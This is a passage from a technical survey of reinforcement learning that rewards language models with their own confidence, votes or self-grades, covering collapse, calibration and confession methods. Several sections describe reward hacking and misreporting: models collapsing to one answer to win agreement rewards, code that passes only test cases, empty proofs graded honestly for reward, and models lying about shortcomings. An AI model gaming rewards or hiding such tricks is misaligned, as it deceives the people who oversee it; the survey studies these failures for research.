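The policy writes eight answers to each question. Suppose the format is always right and the critic ranks the eight without ties, so that their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7. The variance of the win rates is then about 0.107. If half the answers are correct, the variance of the correctness term is 0.25.

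| Group of eight answers | Effective share of self-critique |
|---|---|
| Half correct, critic's ranking unrelated to correctness | 30% |
| Half correct, critic ranks every correct answer above every wrong one | 39% |
| All correct, or all wrong | 100% |

Fan and colleagues subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. Even so, when all eight answers are correct, the one with the best reasoning gets an advantage of +0.5 and the one with the worst gets −0.5. Right and wrong answers would get the same advantages from the answer key alone in a group that is half correct. Self-critique of the reasoning can therefore change the weights as much as the difference between right and wrong answers does.

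Unlike the judges of text, the critic receives the recording along with the two pieces of reasoning, so it can reject a claim about a doorbell if the recording doesn't contain one. Fan and colleagues checked only four of its verdicts against three human annotators, who agreed with all four.

Self-critique raised the score on MMAU test-mini by 1.5 points, but the researchers also used that benchmark to compare schedules for refreshing the critic, so their other three tests are a fairer measure of the gain.

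| Test | Outcome reward only | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| MMSU (spoken language) | 62.1% | 62.5% |
| MMAU-Pro (expert-level audio) | 54.5% | 55.9% |
| MMAR (reasoning about sound, music and speech) | 60.9% | 64.0% |

All three differences favour self-critique, though each comes from a single training run and the first is too small to mean much. On MMSU, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 80.5% on questions that need reasoning and fell from 47.1% to 45.6% on questions about what the model heard. This may be because the reward compares reasoning, and a well-argued answer can still start from a misheard sound.

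The choice of comparison also mattered. In one ablation, the critic compared each answer with fixed reasoning that another model had written, instead of with the other answers in the group. Accuracy was 74.9%, almost the same as the 74.6% without self-critique. One possible reason is that as the policy improves, nearly all of its answers beat the fixed reference and so earn the same score.

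## Using the model's confidence or its agreement with itself as reward

A model's reward can be based entirely on its confidence or the agreement among its answers, without the model writing a judgment of its output. In that case, self-evaluation has a nominal share of 100% and accounts for every difference in reward between competing answers.

### Confidence and voting rewards

Confidence rewards favour text that the model wrote while its predictions were concentrated on a few tokens. Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the policy gives to token $v$ at position $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, and let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary. The token-entropy reward is the average entropy with its sign reversed:

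$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

Self-certainty measures how far the predictions are from giving every token an equal chance:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} \frac{1}{V}\log\frac{1/V}{p_t(v)}.$$

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, one position would contribute the following.

| Predictions | Token-entropy reward | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | −1.39 | 0 |
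| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | −0.94 | 0.43 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | −0.17 | 2.08 |

Neither formula depends on which token the model wrote at that position, so an unlikely token gets the same reward there as a likely one. The choice of token affects the reward only by changing the model's later predictions.

A majority vote uses the final answers instead. If $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are the answers to one question, answer $i$ earns

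$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\big[a_i = \text{the most common of } a_1, \dots, a_N\big].$$

Suppose the policy answers the coat problem eight times. Each answer is the correct £75, the familiar mistake of £80, or £100, which comes from forgetting the cut. The advantages below use GRPO's formula.

| Group | Answer | Times given | Vote reward | Advantage from vote | Advantage from answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
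| Majority right | £75 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| | £80 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| | £100 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Majority wrong | £80 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| | £75 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| | £100 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The vote gives the same rewards as an answer key when the majority is right, but when the majority is wrong, training suppresses the correct answer as strongly as it suppresses £100. The vote rewards are the same in both groups, so a developer who sees only the rewards can't tell which group has the correct majority.

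### Why these rewards sharpen the model

He and colleagues argue that all such rewards amplify the answers a model already favours. They call this sharpening, and their proof for the majority vote goes roughly as follows:

1. Hold the majority answer fixed. The best policy under the usual drift penalty, with strength $\beta$, multiplies the probability of every response that reaches this answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.
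2. If the policy gave the majority answer with probability $p$, it would then give it with probability
$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$
3. One training step goes only part of the way to $p'$, but it does raise $p$.
4. The same answer is now more likely to win the next vote, so the next step raises $p$ again.
5. In the limit, the policy always gives the answer that won the first vote.

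With $\beta = 1$ and full optimisation in each round, an answer that starts at 30% rises to 54%, 76% and then 90%.

The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every step raises its probability. He and colleagues tested both assumptions on four maths problems, training on one problem at a time with 1,024 answers per step. The majority answer stayed the same, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% within 50 steps.

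This argument doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are correct, so whether sharpening helps depends on which answers the model prefers at the start. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer to each question half the time, and when that favourite is wrong, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time. If the favourite is right on 70% of questions, sharpening the model until it always gives its favourite raises accuracy from 44% to 70%. If the favourite is right on only 30% of questions, accuracy falls from 36% to 30%.

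Under the theorem's assumptions, accuracy ends at the share of questions on which the first majority was right, so the theorem can't explain a collapse to near zero unless that share was near zero to begin with. Accuracy can fall below that share only if the majority answers change. This can happen in practice because real training updates one set of weights for all questions, while the theorem treats each question separately.

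He and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on 25 maths questions, one at a time, rewarding low entropy. In 22 cases the model became more confident without changing whether its most likely answer was right. Two questions went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. They then trained the model on six other questions where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and the model learned to solve two questions it hadn't trained on. Those two had also gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they were probably unusually easy to correct.

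### Early gains and later collapse

Majority voting can work well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 answers per question and tested it on three mathematics competitions. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the three training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with the answer key. With the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of the accuracy that training with the answer key eventually produced.

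This is the same model that improved under random rewards, so early parity doesn't tell us how much the content of the votes contributed.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the vote reward jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal for the reward, because a model that answers "1" to everything always agrees with itself.

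He et al. found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They tried five rewards and tuned four training settings, but the model eventually got worse with nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings, it collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

The form of the reward affected how the model failed. When the reward was the product of the token probabilities, answers became too short, because each extra token lowers the product. Rewards that average confidence over tokens led the model to pad its answers with predictable repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded most slowly.

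The starting model mattered too. With majority voting, the rewards of Llama-3.1-8B had stopped matching the answer key by step 40, and those of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. The rewards of DeepSeek's reasoning-trained 1.5B Qwen model continued to match the key more than 80% of the time. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training with an answer key. He et al. propose the collapse step as a low-compute test of a base model. They say it needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as reward accuracy falling below 1%, and measuring reward accuracy requires correct answers.

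### Small datasets and fixed labels

He et al. found that training with majority voting as the reward was stable on small datasets. They trained on 32 to 16,384 DAPO questions, always for 600 steps with 32 questions per step. Training collapsed with 512 or more questions but not with 128 or fewer. When they repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 questions with three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 questions and always collapsed with 512.

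The model saw each question in the smallest set 600 times and each question in the largest about once. Shafayat et al. suggest that this matters because every advantage is zero once all the answers to a question agree, so learning soon stops on a small set. A large set, they suggest, keeps supplying questions on which the answers still disagree, and giving the same answer to every question earns reward on all of them. He et al. report that training on 32 questions moved the model about half as far from its starting point as training on 512.

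Training on a small set can be stable even when the votes are wrong. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the answer key, yet accuracy on two separate competitions improved. That improvement can't have come from information about the right answers, and it resembles the gains from incorrect labels in *Spurious Rewards*.

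Another way to prevent collapse is to fix the labels in advance. Shafayat and colleagues took a majority vote over the model's answers to each question before training, then used the winning answers as labels throughout. This run was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. The reward still depended entirely on self-evaluation, by an earlier snapshot of the model, but the policy could no longer increase its reward by changing the majority answer. Updating the judge therefore caused the instability here, although in Ye and colleagues' experiments with medical rubrics, an updated judge did better than a frozen one.

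Training only on the easiest third of DAPO also delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues could identify those questions without an answer key by measuring how large the majority was among the model's answers.

### Voting compared with checking

Majority voting can't reward a correct answer that most of the samples miss, but self-verification can if the model judges each answer separately and checking is easier than solving the original problem. This fits the Countdown experiment in which self-verification beat a confidence reward. In that experiment, He and colleagues' self-verification raised an instruction-tuned model's accuracy from just over 60% to more than 80%.

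Chen and colleagues had a model invent its own problems and chose between the two kinds of reward by task. For arithmetic, they used the majority vote, because checking an answer takes about as much work as computing it. For programming, the model wrote five unit tests with each problem, and the reward was the fraction that a solution passed. Accuracy on 123 competition problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%. A program ran the tests, but the model decided the correct outputs, so the reward still included self-evaluation.

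### The self-confirming loop and RLER

Tan, Yuan and colleagues describe the instability as a feedback loop in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), a paper for ICML 2026. The more confident the policy is in a mistake, the more consistently it rewards that mistake, and training then makes it more confident.

*Reward noise* is the average gap between an answer's reward and the reward it would earn from an answer key. In the group of eight with the wrong majority, majority voting gives the wrong reward to the five £80 answers and the two £75 answers, so the noise is 7/8, or 0.875. A softer reward gives each answer its share of the vote: 5/8 for £80, 2/8 for £75 and 1/8 for £100. This lowers the noise to 0.59, but when the majority is right, the soft reward has noise of 0.31 and majority voting has none.

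*Skew* compares how much of the noise comes from rewarding wrong answers with how much comes from failing to reward right ones. Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic with artificially corrupted rewards, and found that rewarding wrong answers did more damage for the same amount of noise.

*Coupling* is 1 minus the average gap between the reward $r_i$ that training uses and the reward $\tilde r_i$ that the policy would have given itself:

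$$1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde r_i|,$$

for a group of $G$ answers. This sounds like a measure of how much the reward depends on self-evaluation, but it only measures agreement. If the policy's majority is right, an answer key gives the same rewards as the vote, so the coupling is 1 although the policy had no influence on the reward. Tan and colleagues partly deal with this by reporting coupling separately for wrong majorities, where agreement is harmful.

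Their remedy, RLER, trains two policies together and pools their votes. Suppose the first policy answers the coat problem as in the wrong-majority group, and the second gives £75 six times and £80 twice. On average, £75 gets 50% of the votes, £80 gets 44% and £100 gets 6%, so the correct answer wins. The reward is a blend,

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,(\text{share of the pooled vote}) + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[\text{pooled winner}],$$

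where $\alpha$ is the pair's confidence in the winner. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, each £75 answer earns 0.75 and each £80 answer earns 0.22. RLER also drops some of the answers when the pair disagree, trains each policy on different questions to keep them from becoming too similar, and merges their weights into a single model at the end.

The two policies have equal votes, so about half of each policy's reward depends on its own answers and half on those of a closely related policy. Pooling the votes helps if the policies make different mistakes, but if both usually give the wrong answer £80, the pooled vote will usually be wrong too.

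Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Written self-judgement | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Share of the vote | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
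| Votes across rephrased questions | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |

RLER came within 1.4 points of the answer-key reward and beat the next-best self-reward by 2.2 points. Some of the six tests are small (AIME 2024 has 30 questions), so the 2.2-point gap could easily be noise. The last column fits the sharpening account well, because every self-reward lowered the chance that at least one of eight answers would be right, even when it raised average accuracy. The model had concentrated on its most likely answers and lost some of the correct alternatives it used to produce occasionally.

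Written self-judgement beat confidence rewards on Countdown, but it did worst of all on competition mathematics, where checking a solution can be nearly as hard as finding it. It left the model far less accurate there than before training.

### Filtering the tasks or grounding the reward

When a model also writes its own training questions, developers can use outside information to choose which questions to keep or to score the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately.

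Pu and colleagues train a policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, that writes a short Python program with an input and then predicts what the program prints. A filter runs each program twice and keeps it only if it finishes and prints the same thing both times. The reward for a prediction comes either from the program's real output or from agreement among 16 predictions. The policy also earns a reward for writing programs that it finds hard to predict. Pu and colleagues measure difficulty against either the real output or the output the policy claimed. They repeated the experiment with a tiny artificial language whose programs always output a single whole number.

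| Filter | Difficulty measured against | Predictions scored by | Python accuracy | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
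| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

The untrained model scored about 14% on Python and 53% on the artificial language. With the filter on, rewarding agreement instead of using the real output lowered Python accuracy by at most four points. Without the filter, the policy wrote programs whose output varied from run to run, and even rewards based on real output no longer helped it learn anything useful. Programs in the artificial language couldn't vary this way, and training runs there that used real output for the reward stayed near the starting accuracy.

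The reward in the third row includes no external check, so self-evaluation's share is 100%. That share doesn't reflect the run's dependence on the Python interpreter, which determines what the policy trains on.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep training stable under every reward they tested. It can't be enough in general, because DAPO's competition questions are well-formed problems with definite answers, and majority voting still collapsed on them. The difference may have to do with the supply of new questions. Late in Pu and colleagues' filtered runs, fewer than 1% of new programs were accepted for training, so the policy trained mostly on old ones, much as it would with a small dataset.

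They also used agreement as the reward while letting a fraction of the bad programs through the filter. At 5%, agreement began to diverge from correctness during training, but test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. As the fraction rose from 20% to 40%, test accuracy fell from 65.1% to 0.4%. A broader average that included other tasks still looked good at that point, so a developer watching only the average would have missed the collapse.

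When Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, although letting 5% through from the start had done almost no harm. This is hard to reconcile with the other results unless the timing matters a lot or results vary widely between runs.

### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for repeated rounds of self-rewarding. An answer's reward is the log of its probability under the current model, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. In each round, the model samples pairs of answers, scores them with this reward and trains on them with a loss similar to DPO's.

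With this reward, an ideal update raises every answer's probability to some power above 1, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the power is 2 and the model answers £80 with probability 50%, £75 with 30% and £100 with 20%. The probability of £80 rises to 66% after one update, 87% after two and 98% after three.

The theorem says that after $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each,

$$P\big[\pi_T(y^*_T \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2},$$

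leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $y^*_T$ is the final model's own most probable answer, so the theorem bounds how often the model is unsure of its favourite. A model that is 98% sure of £80 counts as a success. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

The other symbols describe how confident the models are. $\kappa_0$ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its most likely answer. $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its most likely answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest log-probability gap between the most likely answer and the second most likely.

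Fu and colleagues emphasise that $B_T$, the term with $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially, and conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model. But $c$ covers the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$ and $B_T$ can't be larger than $A$. After one round, the bound is therefore at most twice its eventual value. Iteration doesn't remove the harm that a poor starting model does through $c$.

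The bound is also very weak for long answers. If the most probable response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, its total probability is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. If $\gamma\delta$ is 1, $n$ would have to exceed a billion for the bound to be informative.

The guarantee doesn't extend to self-rewarding with written verdicts, even though the paper is presented as an explanation of that method. A written grade depends on the grading instructions and can favour an answer that the model rarely gives. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, written grades disagreed about half the time with the preferences implied by DPO's log-ratio, a close relative of this self-reward. To cover written grades, the theorem would need an assumption about how they relate to log-probability. Any conclusion about quality would also require assuming that the favoured answers are good.

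### Re-scoring an answer with the solution in view

A model's probabilities can contain outside information if it sees something new before it re-scores an answer. In on-policy self-distillation, the policy answers a question without help. A copy of the policy, the self-teacher, then reads the question along with a worked solution and gives a probability to each token that the policy wrote. Training moves the policy's predictions towards the self-teacher's. (The self-distillation in Song and colleagues' work is different, because there the policy imitates revised answers.)

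For the token $y_t$, the difference between the two is

$$d_t = \log \bar\pi(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $z$ is the worked solution and $\bar\pi$ is the self-teacher. Suppose the policy has written that the second 25% applies to £80. The solution applies it to £100, so the self-teacher will probably give "£80" a lower probability than the policy did, and $d_t$ will be negative there.

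If the self-teacher has the same weights as the policy and we remove the solution, $d_t$ is zero for every token. All the new information therefore comes from the solution, and the model contributes a judgment of how well each of its own tokens fits it. If feedback from a test or a person replaced the solution, the new information would come from that feedback, and the model would still judge the fit. If the policy wrote the feedback itself, the whole signal would come from the policy.

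Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *VASPO* that plain self-distillation lowered two models' average scores across six mathematics tests. A token that looks right to a model that can see the solution may not help a policy that has to finish without it.

VASPO gives the self-teacher a smaller role. An answer key scores the final answer, and a critic, which also sees the solution, predicts at each point how likely the policy is to succeed. The advantage of a token is the final score minus this prediction. Where the advantage is positive and the self-teacher clearly disagrees with the policy, the method multiplies it by

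$$w_t = \text{clip}\big(e^{d_t},\ 0.8,\ 1.2\big).$$

If the policy gave a token a probability of 20% and the self-teacher gives it 50%, the ratio is 2.5 and the weight is 1.2. If the self-teacher gives it 10%, the weight is 0.8. The model's re-scoring can therefore change the size of a token's advantage by at most 20% and cannot reverse its sign.

Average accuracy was higher than with ordinary PPO, by 2.6 points for a Qwen model and 1.8 points for an OLMo model. The method introduced the self-teacher and also gave the critic the solution, so the re-scoring may account for only part of the gain.

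## Rewarding a model for judging its own work accurately

When a policy's verdict on its own answers sets its reward, it gets more reward by approving them. Developers can counter this incentive by having a separate grader score each answer and rewarding the policy when its verdict agrees with that score.

### Proofs and self-analyses

An answer key can check a final number, but a proof often doesn't end in one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a language model to grade proofs, and then used it to train another model to write them. They had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Their method has three roles:

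1. The *verifier* reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the verifier earns more the closer it comes to their scores.
2. The *meta-verifier* reads the verifier's analysis and checks that the flaws are real and justify the score. Without it, the verifier could give a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Adding its rating to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, by the meta-verifier's own measure, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.
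3. The *generator* is the policy. It writes a proof, then a self-analysis in the verifier's format that ends in a self-grade.

The generator's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m\big),$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the self-grade, and $m$ is the quality of the self-analysis. The verifier also learned the meta-verifier's job, so it supplies both $s$ and $m$. The table gives the reward when the format and the quality of the analysis both score 1.

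| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-grade of 1 | Self-grade of 0.5 | Self-grade of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The self-grade doesn't affect $s$, only the second term, which is largest when the self-grade equals the verifier's score. Claiming that a failed proof succeeded therefore lowers the reward by 0.24, and claiming that a half-right proof is perfect lowers it by 0.12. A better proof always gets a higher reward than a worse one, regardless of how the policy grades them, because the lowest reward for a correct proof is 0.76 and the highest for a half-right one is 0.62.

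The policy can still learn from problems that are too hard for it. Suppose all eight proofs in a group fail, and four of the self-analyses identify the failure. Those four responses get a reward of 0.24 and the other four get 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. If the reward were the proof score alone, every advantage would be zero.

The incentive is weaker when the policy can't find its mistake. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no defects, even if the proof has obvious errors, so only the comparison of scores penalises a false claim of success. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5, and the policy correctly gives it 0.5 but lists only flaws that don't exist. Then $m$ is 0 and the reward is 0.38. If the policy had claimed that the proof was perfect, the reward would have been 0.50.

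The formula doesn't reward the policy for expressing doubt, either. If the policy thinks a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, its best self-grade is 1, which earns 60% of the second term on average. A self-grade of 0.5 earns 50%.

### How external is the verifier?

In each round of training, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first and then started the generator from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier started from a checkpoint that could both write and verify proofs. The verifier that scores a proof is therefore an earlier version of the policy that wrote it. If its scores count as self-evaluation, then self-evaluation determines the whole reward apart from the format check.

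The generator starts with everything the verifier learned, including its blind spots, so a proof can earn the full reward even if it has a gap that both miss.

The mathematicians' scores limit this problem, at least in the early rounds. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced the human labels with an automatic procedure. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and further runs checked any flaws it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw was confirmed, it received a 1. Unclear cases were dropped or sent to experts. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

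Experts also graded the final model's competition proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These results came from a large search that started with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. The paper has no run without the self-analysis term, so we can't tell how much that term contributed.

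In a smaller test, the model made 32 attempts at each problem and revised each proof until it gave itself full marks or ran out of rounds. The proofs it graded highest scored well above the average of the 32. However, the final verifier scored the proofs, so this result partly measures how well two closely related models agree.

### Stating a probability

A policy can report doubt more precisely if it gives a probability instead of a grade. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy write an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. An answer key then sets $c$ to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward in their method, RLCR, is

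$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecast is. In the coat problem, answering £80 gets a reward of −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.04 at 20%. The correct answer, £75, gets 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 20%.

If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward simplifies to

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The policy earns the most reward on average by stating its true chance of being right, $q = p$. That average is then $p^2$, so the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

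The first term is essential. Under the Brier score alone, a policy that honestly states its probability $p$ of being correct would receive $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is −0.25 for an answer with an even chance of being correct and 0 for one that is sure to be wrong. The policy could therefore get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues raise this objection to earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone.

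Logarithmic loss also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no upper limit, which can make a deliberate mistake the better choice. Even with the correctness term added, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported at 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would earn 0.

### Credit for the answer and credit for the report

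A single reward for the whole response can reinforce the wrong text. In the group of eight failed proofs, the positive advantage for stating that the proof failed also reinforces the failed proof.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by dividing the credit. The policy follows each reasoning step with a short critique and a verdict of 1 or 0. It earns one reward if its final answer matches the answer key, and another if its last verdict correctly marks that answer as right or wrong. The second reward updates only the critiques. The answer key doesn't cover the intermediate steps, so the earlier critiques share the credit for the last verdict.

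OpenAI took the separation further in late 2025 with a method it calls confessions. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-5-Thinking to follow its answer with a second output that reports any misbehaviour, and rewarded this report only for honesty. In the January 2026 post *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues compare the method to an anonymous tip line (quoted in Willison, 2026). Unlike someone using a real tip line, the model can report itself and still keep any reward it gained by misbehaving.

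Suppose a model is asked to fix a program but writes code that works only on the test cases. The tests pass, so it earns the full task reward. If admitting the trick reduced that reward, the model would earn more by hiding it. When accurate self-reporting is rewarded separately, the model can admit the trick without losing any reward. But the trick still earns the full task reward, so developers have to act on the admission, for instance by rejecting the answer or warning the user.

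ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes training a model's confessions 25% of the time. In those cases, the model performed a task and reported on its compliance with OpenAI's safety policy, and the training applied to the report instead of the task. When the model lied or left out shortcomings in its main answer, it often confessed honestly. Training improved this only modestly, so much of the honesty must have been there already. Honesty also has no answer key, so the reward is only as reliable as whatever judges the confession.

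Rewarding accurate judgement can also make a model's answers worse, because some bad answers are very easy to judge. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and to score pairs of its own programs, using test cases to determine which were correct. They warn that if both programs in a pair can be wrong, the model may drift towards writing empty programs, which it can confidently and correctly judge to be wrong. They therefore trained the judging only on pairs with at least one correct program. They also gave no credit for scores far from the correct value, because the model otherwise learned to give every program a middling score.

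DeepSeek's formula has a milder version of this weakness. An empty proof with an honest self-grade of 0 reliably earns 0.24. A serious attempt may earn less if it fails in a way that the policy can't diagnose. Suppose the policy succeeds with probability $p$, fails completely otherwise, always reports failure, and gets half credit on average for its analyses of failed proofs. Its average reward is $0.76p + 0.12(1-p)$, which is below 0.24 when $p$ is less than about 19%. On very hard problems, the policy could therefore earn a higher reward by submitting an empty proof and grading it honestly than by attempting the problem. Shao and colleagues report no such behaviour.

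### A self-evaluation that sets the reward and gets a reward

A model's self-evaluation can contribute to its reward and also be rewarded for accuracy. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on text games, including one in which the agent explores a house and cooks a meal. The game gives points for only a few actions. After each attempt, the agent reviews its actions and labels each one useful (+1) or not (−1). Their method, MISE, averages this label with the game's own reward, so self-evaluation nominally makes up half the reward for each action.

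A further reward keeps the labels in line with the results:

$$r_C = 2\,\text{clip}\big(1.2 - 2\,|p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{self}}|,\ 0,\ 1\big) - 1.$$

Here $p_{\text{real}}$ is the fraction of the available points that the agent won, and $p_{\text{self}}$ is the fraction of its actions that it called useful. An agent that won 70% of the points earns +1 if it called 70% of its actions useful, 0.2 if it called all of them useful, and −1 if it called only 10% useful.

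This reward checks only how many actions the agent labels useful, not which ones. If the agent took twenty actions and won half the points, it can label any ten of them useful and get the full reward. Even when the agent judges every action correctly, the fraction of useful actions may not match the fraction of points won, since an agent can finish the task after many useless actions. Yao and colleagues allow for this by giving the full reward for any gap of up to 0.1.

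### Accuracy on the task and accuracy about the task

In these experiments, rewarding accurate self-assessment usually improves the assessments and does little harm to the answers. The table compares training with and without that reward. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Method and task | Task success, without → with | Self-assessment, without → with |
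|---|---|---|
| RLCR, questions on supplied texts | 63.0% → 62.1% | Calibration error 0.37 → 0.03 |
| RLCR, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | Calibration error 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Stepwise Think-Critique, mathematics | About 48.8% → 48.4% | Wrong answers caught 21.2% → 42.6%; right answers accepted 95.7% → 89.8% |
| MISE, cooking game | 25.6% → 28.9% | Agreement with people's labels of actions 65.9% → 72.3% |

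The RLCR models started from Qwen2.5-7B. Damani and colleagues removed some or all of the relevant text from two thirds of the questions in the first row, so doubt was often justified. The model trained only on correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100% almost every time.

A model can have low calibration error without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong. A model that said "62%" after every answer would have almost no calibration error here, and its average squared error would be about 0.24. RLCR's was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model trained only on correctness. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from correcting general overconfidence. On mathematics, a separate classifier of the same size ranked right answers above wrong ones 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR.

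The reward affected calibration much more than the prompt did. Asking the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even with instructions to skip the analysis.

Damani and colleagues did find a clear trade-off between calibration and accuracy in one version of their model. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, they trained this version to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. On other subjects, it had the lowest calibration error of all the versions, at 0.18, but its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the version without the imitation stage and 47.8% for the untrained model. They suspect that the imitation made the model forget things, in which case the calibration reward didn't cause the drop in accuracy.

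In Stepwise Think-Critique, the trade-off is between two kinds of error in the self-assessment. The critique reward doubled the share of wrong answers that the policy caught, though the policy still missed more than half of them, and it also made the policy reject more right answers. The share of correct verdicts on its final answers rose from about 65% to 71%, averaged over five tests. These figures, and the 48.8% in the table, come from counts in the paper's appendix.

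Xu and colleagues report that their method beat the base model by 7.2 points, but the run without the critique reward did about as well, so ordinary reinforcement learning must account for nearly all of the gain. They trained a single 1.5-billion-parameter model with one random seed. They also tried using the critiques to reward individual steps, so that the policy's verdicts set part of its own reward. First-attempt accuracy rose by 1.2 points, but the chance of at least one success in eight attempts fell by 0.5 points, and they don't consider this a reliable gain.

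With MISE, more accurate labels can directly improve the policy because they are part of the reward for its actions. The untrained agent had a strong bias towards checking its inventory, and called this useful 81% of the time. Inventory checks grew from 8.5% of its actions to 24.3% without the calibration reward, but only to 14.3% with it. Replacing the labels with random ones lowered the success rate to 19.0%, below the 24.5% from training on the game's rewards alone, so the content of the labels evidently mattered. The figures for label accuracy are less certain because they are based on 764 actions from only 44 attempts.

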